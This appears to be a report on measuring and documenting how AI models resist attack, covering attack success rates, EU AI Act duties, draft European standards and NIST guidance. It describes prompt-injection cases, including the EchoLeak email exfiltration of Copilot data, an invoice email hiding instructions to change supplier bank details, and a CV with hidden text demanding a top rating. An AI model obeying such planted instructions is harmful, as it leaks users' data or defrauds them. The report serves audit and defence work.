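# Documenting and quantifying how AI models behave under attack, for compliance and internal risk review

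## What is being documented, and for whom

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking an AI system, under recorded conditions, to learn whether an outsider or a user could make it do something its makers or owners have forbidden. Most of the systems tested rely on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and now answer questions, read documents and operate other software. Organisations that supply or use these systems keep the test results as evidence for regulators, outside auditors or their own management, who may want to know how well the system resists attack. They most often report a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR).

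A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files, shows what such tests look for. Until Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025, a stranger could make the assistant leak confidential data by sending an employee one specially written email, without the employee clicking on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this kind of weakness as practical and severe in products already on the market. *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it maliciously. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more ways an email could draw data out of the same product. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot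 Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the email could sit unread in the inbox. Microsoft has patched all three routes, and the finders know of no affected customers.

The weakness comes from the way language models take in text. For each question, an assistant of this kind builds one long passage from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's question and any emails or files found by a search. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many security flaws in these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. Older software had a similar problem with databases, and programmers largely solved it by keeping commands and data apart. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that the same cure will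 ever work for language models. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text, so it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks less likely to work and limit the harm they do, but probably cannot rule them out.

Prompt injection means giving a system instructions that make it act against its intended use. In an indirect injection such as the EchoLeak attack, the attacker plants text in material that the assistant will later read, and the person using the assistant is the victim. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. A jailbreak also comes from the user, who tries to get a model to do something its provider has trained or instructed it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. A record of tests has to distinguish between these attacks. A firm whose assistant reads letters from strangers may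 learn very little from a provider's jailbreak results, because it has to worry about the people who write the letters rather than the employees who use the assistant.

The attack goal is the one forbidden outcome that counts as success for the attacker. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, relays a case from the security company Barracuda in which an invoice email carried hidden instructions for the assistant summarising the inbox. The assistant was to add a fake priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. Barracuda also described a CV with hidden text instructing a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. It did not disclose how widespread the email campaign it had analysed was, so these cases show that attackers are trying the method, but not how often it works. NIST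 sorts attackers' aims into four kinds: disrupting a service, making it produce what the attacker wants, extracting private information, and enabling misuse that the owner has tried to prevent. The invoice is an example of the second kind, EchoLeak of the third, and a jailbreak usually of the fourth.

A threat model describes who the attacker is and what knowledge, access, resources and aims they have. The attacker in the EchoLeak case needed only the ability to put a document where the assistant would read it. Other attackers can question the system directly, tamper with its training data, or alter the model itself if the provider has published its weights (the numbers set by training). NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have minimal knowledge of how it works, and grey-box if their knowledge falls in between.

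### From examples to a rate

Organisations look for these weaknesses through red teaming, meaning organised attempts to make a system misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how red teams traditionally gathered qualitative information about a system's weak points and the attacks that exploited them. Testers increasingly turn the results into rates, and use these to argue that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

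Finding an example of a successful attack and measuring how often attacks succeed require different records. A team looking for examples can stop when it finds one. A single working email was enough to show that Copilot had a serious flaw. A team measuring a rate has to choose a list of attack goals beforehand, try them all, and record the failures as carefully as the successes. If it keeps only its most promising attacks, the rate depends on that selection as much as on the system.

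Counting real incidents is an alternative to deliberate testing, but the public record is thin. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to defend against injection, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count cannot confirm it, because the number would also be low if attackers had seldom tried or victims had not noticed. Deliberate tests at least involve a known number of attempts.

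Suppose, then, that a company tests its email assistant against 200 attack goals. One goal is to get the assistant to reveal a salary list, another to have it change a supplier's bank details, and so on through the list. For each goal the testers write a malicious email, let the assistant process it and look at what happens. A judge (a person, a fixed rule or another AI model) decides whether the attack achieved its goal. The judge counts 12 successes:

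12 ÷ 200 = 0.06, or an ASR of 6% of goals.

This is an accurate summary of what the judge recorded, but it is a poor basis for a decision until the company adds several facts.

Each try at a goal is an attempt, and the number of attempts that the testers allow per goal is the attempt budget, written *k*. If *k* = 1, the 6% is the success rate of an attacker who sends one email per goal and gives up. If *k* = 10, the attacker is more persistent, and the same 6% is a better result for the defender. When the budget allows more than one attempt, the rate can also be calculated per attempt. An entry in a catalogue that the OECD hosts, but whose entries it does not vet, defines the rate this way, as successful attempts divided by all attempts. If the company's testers made ten attempts at every goal, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each of the 12 successful goals, the rate per attempt is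 12 out of 2,000, or 0.6%. Both percentages are correct, and a supplier could truthfully report only the smaller one, so a report has to state what it counted.

The attackers' skill matters as much as their persistence. Twelve successes by a junior employee working through a list of old attacks should worry a company more than 12 by specialists using an adaptive attack, because better attackers would probably have achieved more than the junior employee did. In an adaptive attack, the specialists study the defence and redesign their emails to get round it.

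The 6% refers to the assistant the testers attacked, and a date and a brand name are not enough to identify it. Providers update their models, and the companies that use them rewrite system prompts, often without changing the product name. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system prompt and the settings that govern how a model picks its words as part of the system under test, and note that some jailbreaks work by changing those settings.

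The judge can be wrong as well. Some goals are easy to judge. A log shows whether data left the company, for example. For others, such as whether an answer gives real help with a crime, someone has to read and weigh the text. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the standard the testers care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks company policy, from the judge used in its place, which may be only a program that searches for certain words. A judge that missed one in four real successes would have recorded 12 when there were 16, and the true rate would be 8%.

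The percentage also doesn't show how serious each success was. The 12 achieved goals might all be disclosures of meeting times, or they might include disclosure of the supplier's bank details.

### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained component alone, while the system is the whole product people use, including its instructions, filters, tools and permissions. EchoLeak was a failure of the system. Reddy and Gujral report that the attack had to get past a filter meant to catch injected instructions, a step that removed links from answers, and a restriction on where the page could load content from. Typing harmful questions into the model alone would not have tested any of these defenses.

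Different organisations often control the different layers. A provider supplies an AI system under its own name and a deployer uses it, but the model inside may come from a third company. NIST points out that a weakness in a widely used model can spread to many applications, and that each application can add further risks by giving the model access to private data. A deployer that receives a provider's test results therefore has evidence about a component, but still has to find out how that component behaves when it can read the company's email.

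The system can also be safer than the model. Two companies' assistants might each follow 6% of the malicious instructions they meet, but one can only summarise emails while the other can change payment details. For the second company, David C's advice is to assume the worst case, in which the attacker directly controls every tool the assistant can use, and to rely mainly on fixed rules outside the model, such as denying the assistant access to powerful tools whenever it is reading mail from strangers. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier records. With an approval step in place, testers might count 12 successes if the attacker's goal is to make the assistant propose the false change, but none if the goal is to get money out of the account. A risk manager would want both results, because keeping the second at zero depends on an employee noticing the fraud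 every time.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that failures can arise from interactions between components, which makes it hard to know when testing the model alone is enough. Model tests alone look insufficient for an assistant that reads outside material and can act on it, but they may be enough to support a claim strictly about what a model will or won't write in answer to a question.

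### Tests, audits and the people who read them

A test produces observations, for example that attacks on a particular version achieved 12 of 200 goals on particular days. An audit is a judgement about whether those observations, together with other evidence, support a claim. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will keep to stated behaviour under stated conditions and by stated criteria. For the email assistant, the claim might be that the current version, configured as the company uses it, does not disclose confidential data or alter payment records in response to incoming mail, when the attacker is an outsider who can send up to ten emails per goal. The claim also needs an acceptance criterion, the result at which it counts as supported, and this has to be set before the test. If the company had set the limit at 4 goals in 200, the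 assistant would have failed. If it had set no limit, someone could look at the 12 successes, decide that anything under 10% is acceptable and declare a pass on the same data.

Besides test results, an auditor may examine evidence such as logs, monitoring records and documents on how the company built and runs the system. How much of this an auditor sees depends on access. Owotogbe and colleagues describe black-box access, which allows an auditor to question the system and observe its answers; white-box access, which also shows the model's internal workings; and "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, data and the company's own test results. Outside-the-box access can matter because an auditor with only black-box access could rerun the 200 goals but could not find out that the company had run the test five times and reported the best round.

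The people who read this evidence use it to make different decisions. A regulator or a conformity assessor (a body that checks a product against legal requirements) has to decide whether the system meets the law, and so whether it can go on sale or remain on the market. Legal requirements tend to be general. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, and a regulator cannot tell from a test result of 6% alone whether a system meets that standard. The provider has to explain why it tested against these attackers and why it set the limit where it did.

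An external auditor or certifier decides whether to sign a statement that the evidence supports the claim, or that the organisation meets a published standard. It cares less about whether 6% is a good result than about whether the number is sound and the test matched the claim. If the claim covers the assistant as employees use it but the testers attacked only the model, the auditor should withhold or narrow the statement, no matter how low the rate is.

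An internal risk committee decides whether to deploy the system and on what terms. It has to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards. David C insists that the people who own this risk should know that no product can remove prompt injection entirely, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. The committee will want to see which 12 goals the attackers achieved and how much harm each would have done. Unlike most outside readers, it can also change the system. It could remove the assistant's access to payment records, for example, or require a person to approve each change the assistant makes. The 6% figure would then no longer apply, and the testers would have to measure again.

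## What EU law and its draft standards ask for

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires some AI systems to be resistant to attack and requires their providers to keep evidence of this. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as biometric identification or screening job applicants. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that other EU laws regulate and that needs an outside assessment. A tool that screens CVs, like the one that received a hidden instruction to award 10 out of 10, would normally be high-risk. An assistant that summarises office email normally would not, so these rules would probably not have required Microsoft to test Copilot against an attack like EchoLeak.

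The duties in the EU AI Act that bear on attack tests are in Article 15 (robustness and cybersecurity), Article 9 (risk management and testing), Annex IV (contents of the technical file), Article 13 (information that deployers must receive) and Article 43 (who checks that the system complies). None of them sets a maximum attack success rate or any other required level of resistance.

### Postponement to 2027 and 2028

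The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026) moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to its preamble, the dates moved because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

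Commentaries differ on when the EU adopted this regulation, probably because the procedure had several steps. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council decided on 29 June. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, dates the regulation 8 July 2026, which EUR-Lex's record of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists as the date of signature. The Official Journal published the text on 24 July, and the regulation took effect on 27 July.

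The delay covers Articles 9, 11, 13, 15 and 18. Article 43, which is in a different part of the Act, kept its original date of 2 August 2026. However, assessors have no binding requirements to check a system against until December 2027.

The high-risk rules do not apply to a CV-screening tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 unless the provider later changes its design significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A provider that replaced the language model inside its product after the December 2027 deadline would struggle to argue that the design was unchanged, but the regulation does not explicitly define replacing the model as a significant change.

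### From an "appropriate level" to a signed test report

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Researchers usually call resistance to attack "adversarial robustness", but the Act treats it as cybersecurity. The article's paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a badly scanned CV, while its paragraph on cybersecurity covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

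The difference in labels affects measurement. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which may or may not cover attack tests. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but Article 15 has no equivalent requirement for cybersecurity.

Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection is not listed by name, but hidden text in a CV, for example, fits easily under inputs designed to make the model err. Theft of a system's data fits under attacks on confidentiality. A jailbreak is harder to place because the person doing it is often an authorised user rather than an unauthorised third party.

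Article 9 partly covers jailbreaks. Providers must estimate the risks that arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as normal use, and attempts to talk a system out of its restrictions are now easy to foresee. However, the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

The same article is the closest the Act comes to setting a pass mark. Providers must test a system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose and that they defined before the test. For the CV tool, a provider might define an attack goal as getting one particular unqualified applicant onto a shortlist, allow one CV per goal, and decide that the system passes if attackers achieve no more than 2 of 200 goals. The provider can choose the threshold, but choosing it after the test would break the rule,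 even if the figure were sensible.

The word "probabilistic" is ambiguous. A provider could read it as a limit on the share of goals that attackers achieve in the test, or as a limit on the underlying rate at which attackers succeed, which a test of 200 goals can only estimate. A system that passes under the first, looser reading may fail under the second.

Under Article 9, a system that passes the test can go on the market only if someone has also judged its residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article doesn't specify who makes this judgement, but the provider must run the risk management system, so the provider also makes the judgement, at least in the first instance.

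All of this has to appear in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. As amended, Article 11 states that the documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities what they need to assess it. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents, and several items concern attack tests directly:

- the version of the system and how it relates to earlier versions
- any pre-trained systems or third-party tools, and how the provider used or modified them
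- the testing procedures and data, and the metrics for robustness and the other requirements
- the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the cybersecurity measures in place
- an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this particular system

Annex IV asks for "all test reports", so a file that holds only the best of several rounds is incomplete. But it has no item for the attempt budget, the attackers' knowledge or the reliability of the judge who counted the successes. A careful provider would include these under testing procedures, and one that left them out would struggle to explain why its metric is appropriate. Still, a provider could put something under every heading of Annex IV and leave an outsider unable to interpret the success rate.

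Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and may simplify parts of their quality management system. The Commission has to draw up the form, and outside assessors must accept it. These companies must still meet the security requirement. The marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Articles 9, 11 and 15 still apply to them in full. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to preparing and keeping the technical documentation.

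### What reaches the deployer, and what has to come from the model's supplier

A deployer, such as the hospital that uses the CV tool to hire nurses, receives the instructions for use but does not automatically receive the technical file. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and validated and that the deployer can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. They must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

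Metrics are compulsory only for accuracy. A provider could therefore describe its cybersecurity level in words, leaving the hospital with no rate to compare with a competitor's. The duty to describe circumstances may be more useful to the hospital. For example, if the provider tested the tool only on typed English CVs and has reason to think that scanned documents or other languages make attacks easier, the instructions must include this.

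Many products contain a language model trained by a company other than the provider. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Regulation 2026/1744 also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

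A related rule covers a company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, such as by adapting a general assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use. A company planning a conversion should check for that exclusion first, because without the provider's help it may be able to test the system only from the outside.

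*Article 18*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the technical documentation, including the test logs and reports, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. They must also keep the records of the quality management system and any decisions by outside assessors for the same period. Few language models are likely to remain available that long. Once a supplier has withdrawn a model, nobody can rerun the attacks, so an authority investigating an old system will have to work from whatever the testers recorded.

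### When an outsider checks the file

Article 43 sets out who assesses whether a high-risk system complies. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. The provider of the CV tool would choose the attacks, set the threshold, run the test, judge the residual risk and sign the EU declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes responsibility for meeting the law. An authority can demand the file later, but no outsider has to read it before the tool goes on sale.

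Biometric systems follow a stricter procedure. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards (European standards cited in the Official Journal) or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself). If neither exists, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, as described in *Annex VII* (European Commission's edition). An independent specialist therefore reads the attack results, but works mostly from evidence that the provider has assembled.

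For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. If that law lets a manufacturer skip the outside assessment, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that could otherwise assess its own product may therefore need an outside assessment if a standard is missing.

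Any high-risk system must undergo a new assessment after a substantial modification. Providers of systems that keep learning do not have to repeat the assessment for changes that they planned and documented at the time of the original one.

Some providers will be able to show compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to office software. If a high-risk AI system falls under that law and fulfils its conditions, the amended Article 42 treats the system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The preamble limits this to requirements that the product's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers, so a risk committee should check whether the declaration deals with attacks on the model as well as conventional hacking.

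### A rule on misuse that already applies

An Article 5 amendment about resistance to misuse took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the main high-risk duties. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers both products designed for this purpose and general image generators, the latter if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result that needs no significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

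According to the preamble of Regulation 2026/1744, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to bypass them. So for these two kinds of material, resistance to jailbreaks helps determine whether a provider may sell an image generator in the EU.

The regulation sets no tolerable rate here either. "Reproducible" suggests that a single chance result would not be enough for a ban, so the number of attempts behind each success matters. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider without test records would be in a weak position. Testers also face legal limits, because producing child sexual abuse material is a crime. The preamble leaves room for legitimate red teaming to check compliance with the ban, but ties this to defences in national law. A team needs to settle its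 legal position before running such a test.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models separately from the products that contain them. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, with significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale through the companies that build on them. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has required providers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests to identify and reduce systemic risks.

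Unlike Article 15, this provision explicitly mentions adversarial testing, but it doesn't require a provider to hire outside testers. The Act's explanatory preamble (*Recital 114*, European Commission edition) refers to internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate".

Annex XI, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, criteria, metrics and the method it used to identify the model's limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe the arrangements for internal or external red teaming and any adaptations of the model, such as further training to make it behave as intended. Again, the law sets no level that the results must reach.

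A voluntary Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that signs up must write a Safety and Security Framework before releasing a model. The framework sets out when evaluations take place, which risks they address, how the company will reduce those risks and who is responsible. Signatories analyse the risks with methods that include simulations and adversarial testing, and must decide whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development or release. A Model Report documents how the company applied the framework to a particular model, including its risk assessment, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The company submits each report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

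The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, although providers can rely on a code to show how they meet their obligations if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate.

These documents cover models rather than products. A Model Report might describe thorough attempts to extract help with biological weapons without covering whether hidden text in a CV can change a ranking. The CV tool's provider would still have to test that itself, using the access it negotiated under Article 25.

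### The draft standards

European standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into engineering practice. When the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, are preparing these standards at the Commission's request.

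CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft on cybersecurity better known as prEN 18282, is the draft standard closest to attack testing. It supports the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15 and sets out a sequence of steps for providers. A provider determines the circumstances in which its system operates, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, works out which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the whole process. The draft has a separate heading for threats to generative models, including large language models. This is welcome because the draft defines an adversarial example as a normal input with a small disturbance, such as noise in a photograph, which hardly covers an attack like a paragraph of instructions hidden in a CV.

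Clause 11 covers verification and testing. Its headings include red-team testing, acceptance criteria, the points in a system's life that trigger tests, and tests for poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential information and exploitation of the model. The headings under adversarial testing include identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Annex IV of the Act has no equivalent item for the attacker's knowledge, so the standard could make test files easier to interpret even if it adds no numbers.

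According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. These could be figures, or conditions that a provider's own figures must meet. The part on acceptance criteria shares a single page with red-team testing and the opening of clause 12, so there is little room to list pass marks for different kinds of system. According to the draft's introduction, following the document does not guarantee protection against every attack, and providers may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if they justify this in the technical documentation.

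Clause 12 covers documentation under headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use. Documentation organized this way would let a reader trace a test result back to the danger that prompted the test. The definitions also help identify which system the testers attacked, because the draft's term "configuration" includes system prompts, execution settings and integration settings.

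CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, is a companion draft that supports Article 9 and covers test plans, test reports and the evaluation of residual risk. It counts intentional misuse as a kind of foreseeable misuse, which supports including jailbreaks in the risk file. According to its scope, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

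In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 and prEN 18228 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. Both drafts carry a warning that they may change and should not be referred to as European Standards, so neither can yet give a presumption of conformity. The same is true of prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, as long as it keeps the "pr" prefix that marks a draft. EN 18286, on quality management, is further along, and its draft went out for enquiry in October 2025. Even a published standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Citation of EN 18286 would support a claim about how a provider organises its work, but wouldn't show that a particular system resists attack.

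The technical file must list the cited standards that a provider has applied, or describe in detail the solutions it used instead. A provider working from drafts has to write the detailed description. The description can follow the structure of prEN 18282, as long as the provider doesn't present this as compliance with a harmonised standard.

### Whether "appropriate" gives an auditor a criterion

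There are good reasons not to set a maximum attack success rate in law. High-risk systems range from CV filters to parts of medical devices, and a failure rate that is tolerable in one may be unacceptable in another. Attack methods also change faster than legislation. In addition, a success rate depends on the test that produced it. Suppose the Act required every system to stay below 5%. A provider whose inexperienced testers tried each goal once and succeeded 3% of the time would pass. A provider whose specialists made 50 attempts at each goal and achieved 8% of the goals would fail, although its system might well be safer. Providers would soon learn to commission weak tests. To prevent this, the law would have to prescribe the attackers, goals, budget and judge as well as the limit, separately for each type of system.

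The existing text still requires providers to choose a threshold before testing, explain why the metric suits the system and keep all the reports. An auditor can check each step and reject a file if the threshold is dated after the test or if the testers attacked a different version from the one on sale.

A provider can follow every step and still choose a lenient limit. Two makers of CV tools could run identical tests, one with a limit of 1% and the other with a limit of 10%, and nothing in Article 15 would show an auditor that the second limit was too lenient. Recruitment tools undergo only self-assessment, so the company that chooses the limit also decides whether it is appropriate. Providers have an interest in choosing limits that their products already meet.

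*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. *Article 15*, a checklist by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, is an attempt to turn that article of the Act into an audit. Its yes-or-no items include whether the system's accuracy, error rates and limits are on record and whether robustness test reports exist, so an auditor could answer yes to both for a system that had performed badly in every test.

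The flexible wording therefore works reasonably well for auditing how a provider reached its conclusion, but poorly for auditing the conclusion itself. Without a legal threshold, the best available substitute is comparison with other systems. Under CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft, providers are expected to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they decide whether a system is suitable for the market. If most CV tools kept attackers' success rate below 1% in a common test, a provider that accepted 10% would need to justify that figure. This comparison depends on a common test, but Article 15 requires the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks. The European AI Board, in which each member state has a representative, may contribute to benchmarks and common criteria, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's edition. Until these exist, an auditor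 who considers a threshold too lenient can challenge the provider's reasoning but has no agreed figure to compare the threshold with.

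## What US guidance, certification schemes and internal risk reviews ask for

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so most US guidance on attack testing is voluntary. The main document is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, published in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: Govern (who is responsible), Map (what the system is for and what could go wrong), Measure (tests and metrics) and Manage (what to do about the results).

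The item on attacks is Measure 2.7, under which organisations evaluate a system's security and resilience and document the findings. NIST's companion playbook, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, suggests tracking red-teaming activities, the rate of anomalous events and system downtime. Resilience here means the ability to return to normal after something goes wrong. Security includes resilience, but also covers avoiding, protecting against and responding to attacks. The email assistant's ASR of 6% therefore describes only protection. A file that followed Measure 2.7 closely would also record how long staff took to notice the 12 successful attacks and undo the damage.

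The framework also recommends that organisations document their test data, metrics and tools, and show how the system performs under conditions similar to actual use. People who did not build the system should help assess it. Organisations should also record the risks they cannot or will not measure, and the residual risks to customers and users. The framework does not set a tolerable level of risk. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI is more specific about attacks, and suggests red teaming against prompt injection and checking that further training has not weakened a model's safeguards.

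On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", which several US agencies now use instead of "artificial intelligence", even for ordinary business systems. The new framework's emblem shows the same four functions. A company that claims to follow the framework should state which version it means.

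### NIST's drafts on testing and reporting

The framework calls for documented tests but doesn't include instructions for reporting them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began to fill this gap in January 2026 with a draft, AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers only automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program or another model scores. CAISI says these benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

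The draft mainly covers what models can do, although it states that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The practices suit a company that replays 200 fixed malicious emails and lets a program score the results, because this is close to an automated benchmark. They fit less well when specialists invent new attacks as they go.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes the draft's practices on analysis and reporting, which would improve most attack reports. Evaluators should quantify the uncertainty in their results, which has two main sources. Models can respond differently to the same input, so a second run of the same 200 goals might produce 9 or 15 successes instead of 12. The 200 goals are also only a sample of what attackers might try, and a different 200 could produce a different rate. The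 draft also warns that the calculation may leave out other variation, such as that caused by the format of the prompts.

The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as the total. For the email assistant, this would mean listing the 12 goals the attackers achieved. The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the records of what a model received and produced, as an emerging practice. Transcripts let a reader check the judge's decisions. In an attack test they also contain working attacks, so a company may prefer to show them to an auditor in confidence.

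The last reporting practice is to qualify claims. "The assistant blocks 94% of attacks" is unqualified. A qualified version would be that attackers using up to ten fixed emails per goal achieved 12 of 200 goals against a named version of the assistant, as counted by a particular judge.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually repeating each task five times, and found that one system can fail on the same tasks each time while another with the same average score fails on different tasks in each run.

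If the same 12 attacks succeed in every round, the company can study and fix those 12 weaknesses. If a different 12 succeed each time, an attacker who keeps trying could achieve as many as 60 of the 200 goals over five rounds, far more than the 6% achieved in one round. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they studied ordinary disturbances such as reworded requests and failing services. An attacker searches for the wording that does the most damage, so good results on their tests would not establish resistance to attack.

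*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for third-party evaluators, builds on AI 800-2, but an evaluator cannot cite it as a standard for an attack test. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, plus the European Union. The guide excludes "safeguard or 'red-team testing'", even when the testing is automated, as when a program checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. It also excludes the interpretation of results and most questions specific to AI agents.

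Some of its advice still applies to attack tests. It advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which would help catch a judge that misses one successful attack in four. It also advises them to record each change they make while refining a test, with the reason and the effect on the results. That record would show whether testers kept adjusting the attacks, the judge or the defences until they got the result they wanted. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, takes a broader approach in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which proposes disclosure principles for evaluations in general.

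NIST's second draft on testing, AI 200-2, appeared in August 2026 and is about designing an assessment. It introduces the "TEVV-Athlon", named after test, evaluation, verification and validation. As NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) explains, an organisation starts from its own objectives and builds a set of "Events" and "Tools" to test the system. These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The consultant Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages:

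- articulate and organize
- define and construct
- apply and measure
- synthesize and interrogate

The company with the email assistant might begin by asking whether a stranger could use incoming mail to redirect a payment. It could then choose a red-team exercise and a trial with real employees as its Events. The data might cover how often the assistant proposes a false change, how often employees approve it and how quickly someone notices. In the last stage, the company would use these results to judge whether the assistant should have access to payment records.

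There is no standard list of tests that every system must pass, so adversarial testing is compulsory only if the organisation's objectives call for it. In an earlier pilot, NIST (2025) combined red teaming with model testing and field testing, and gathered both expert judgements and users' impressions.

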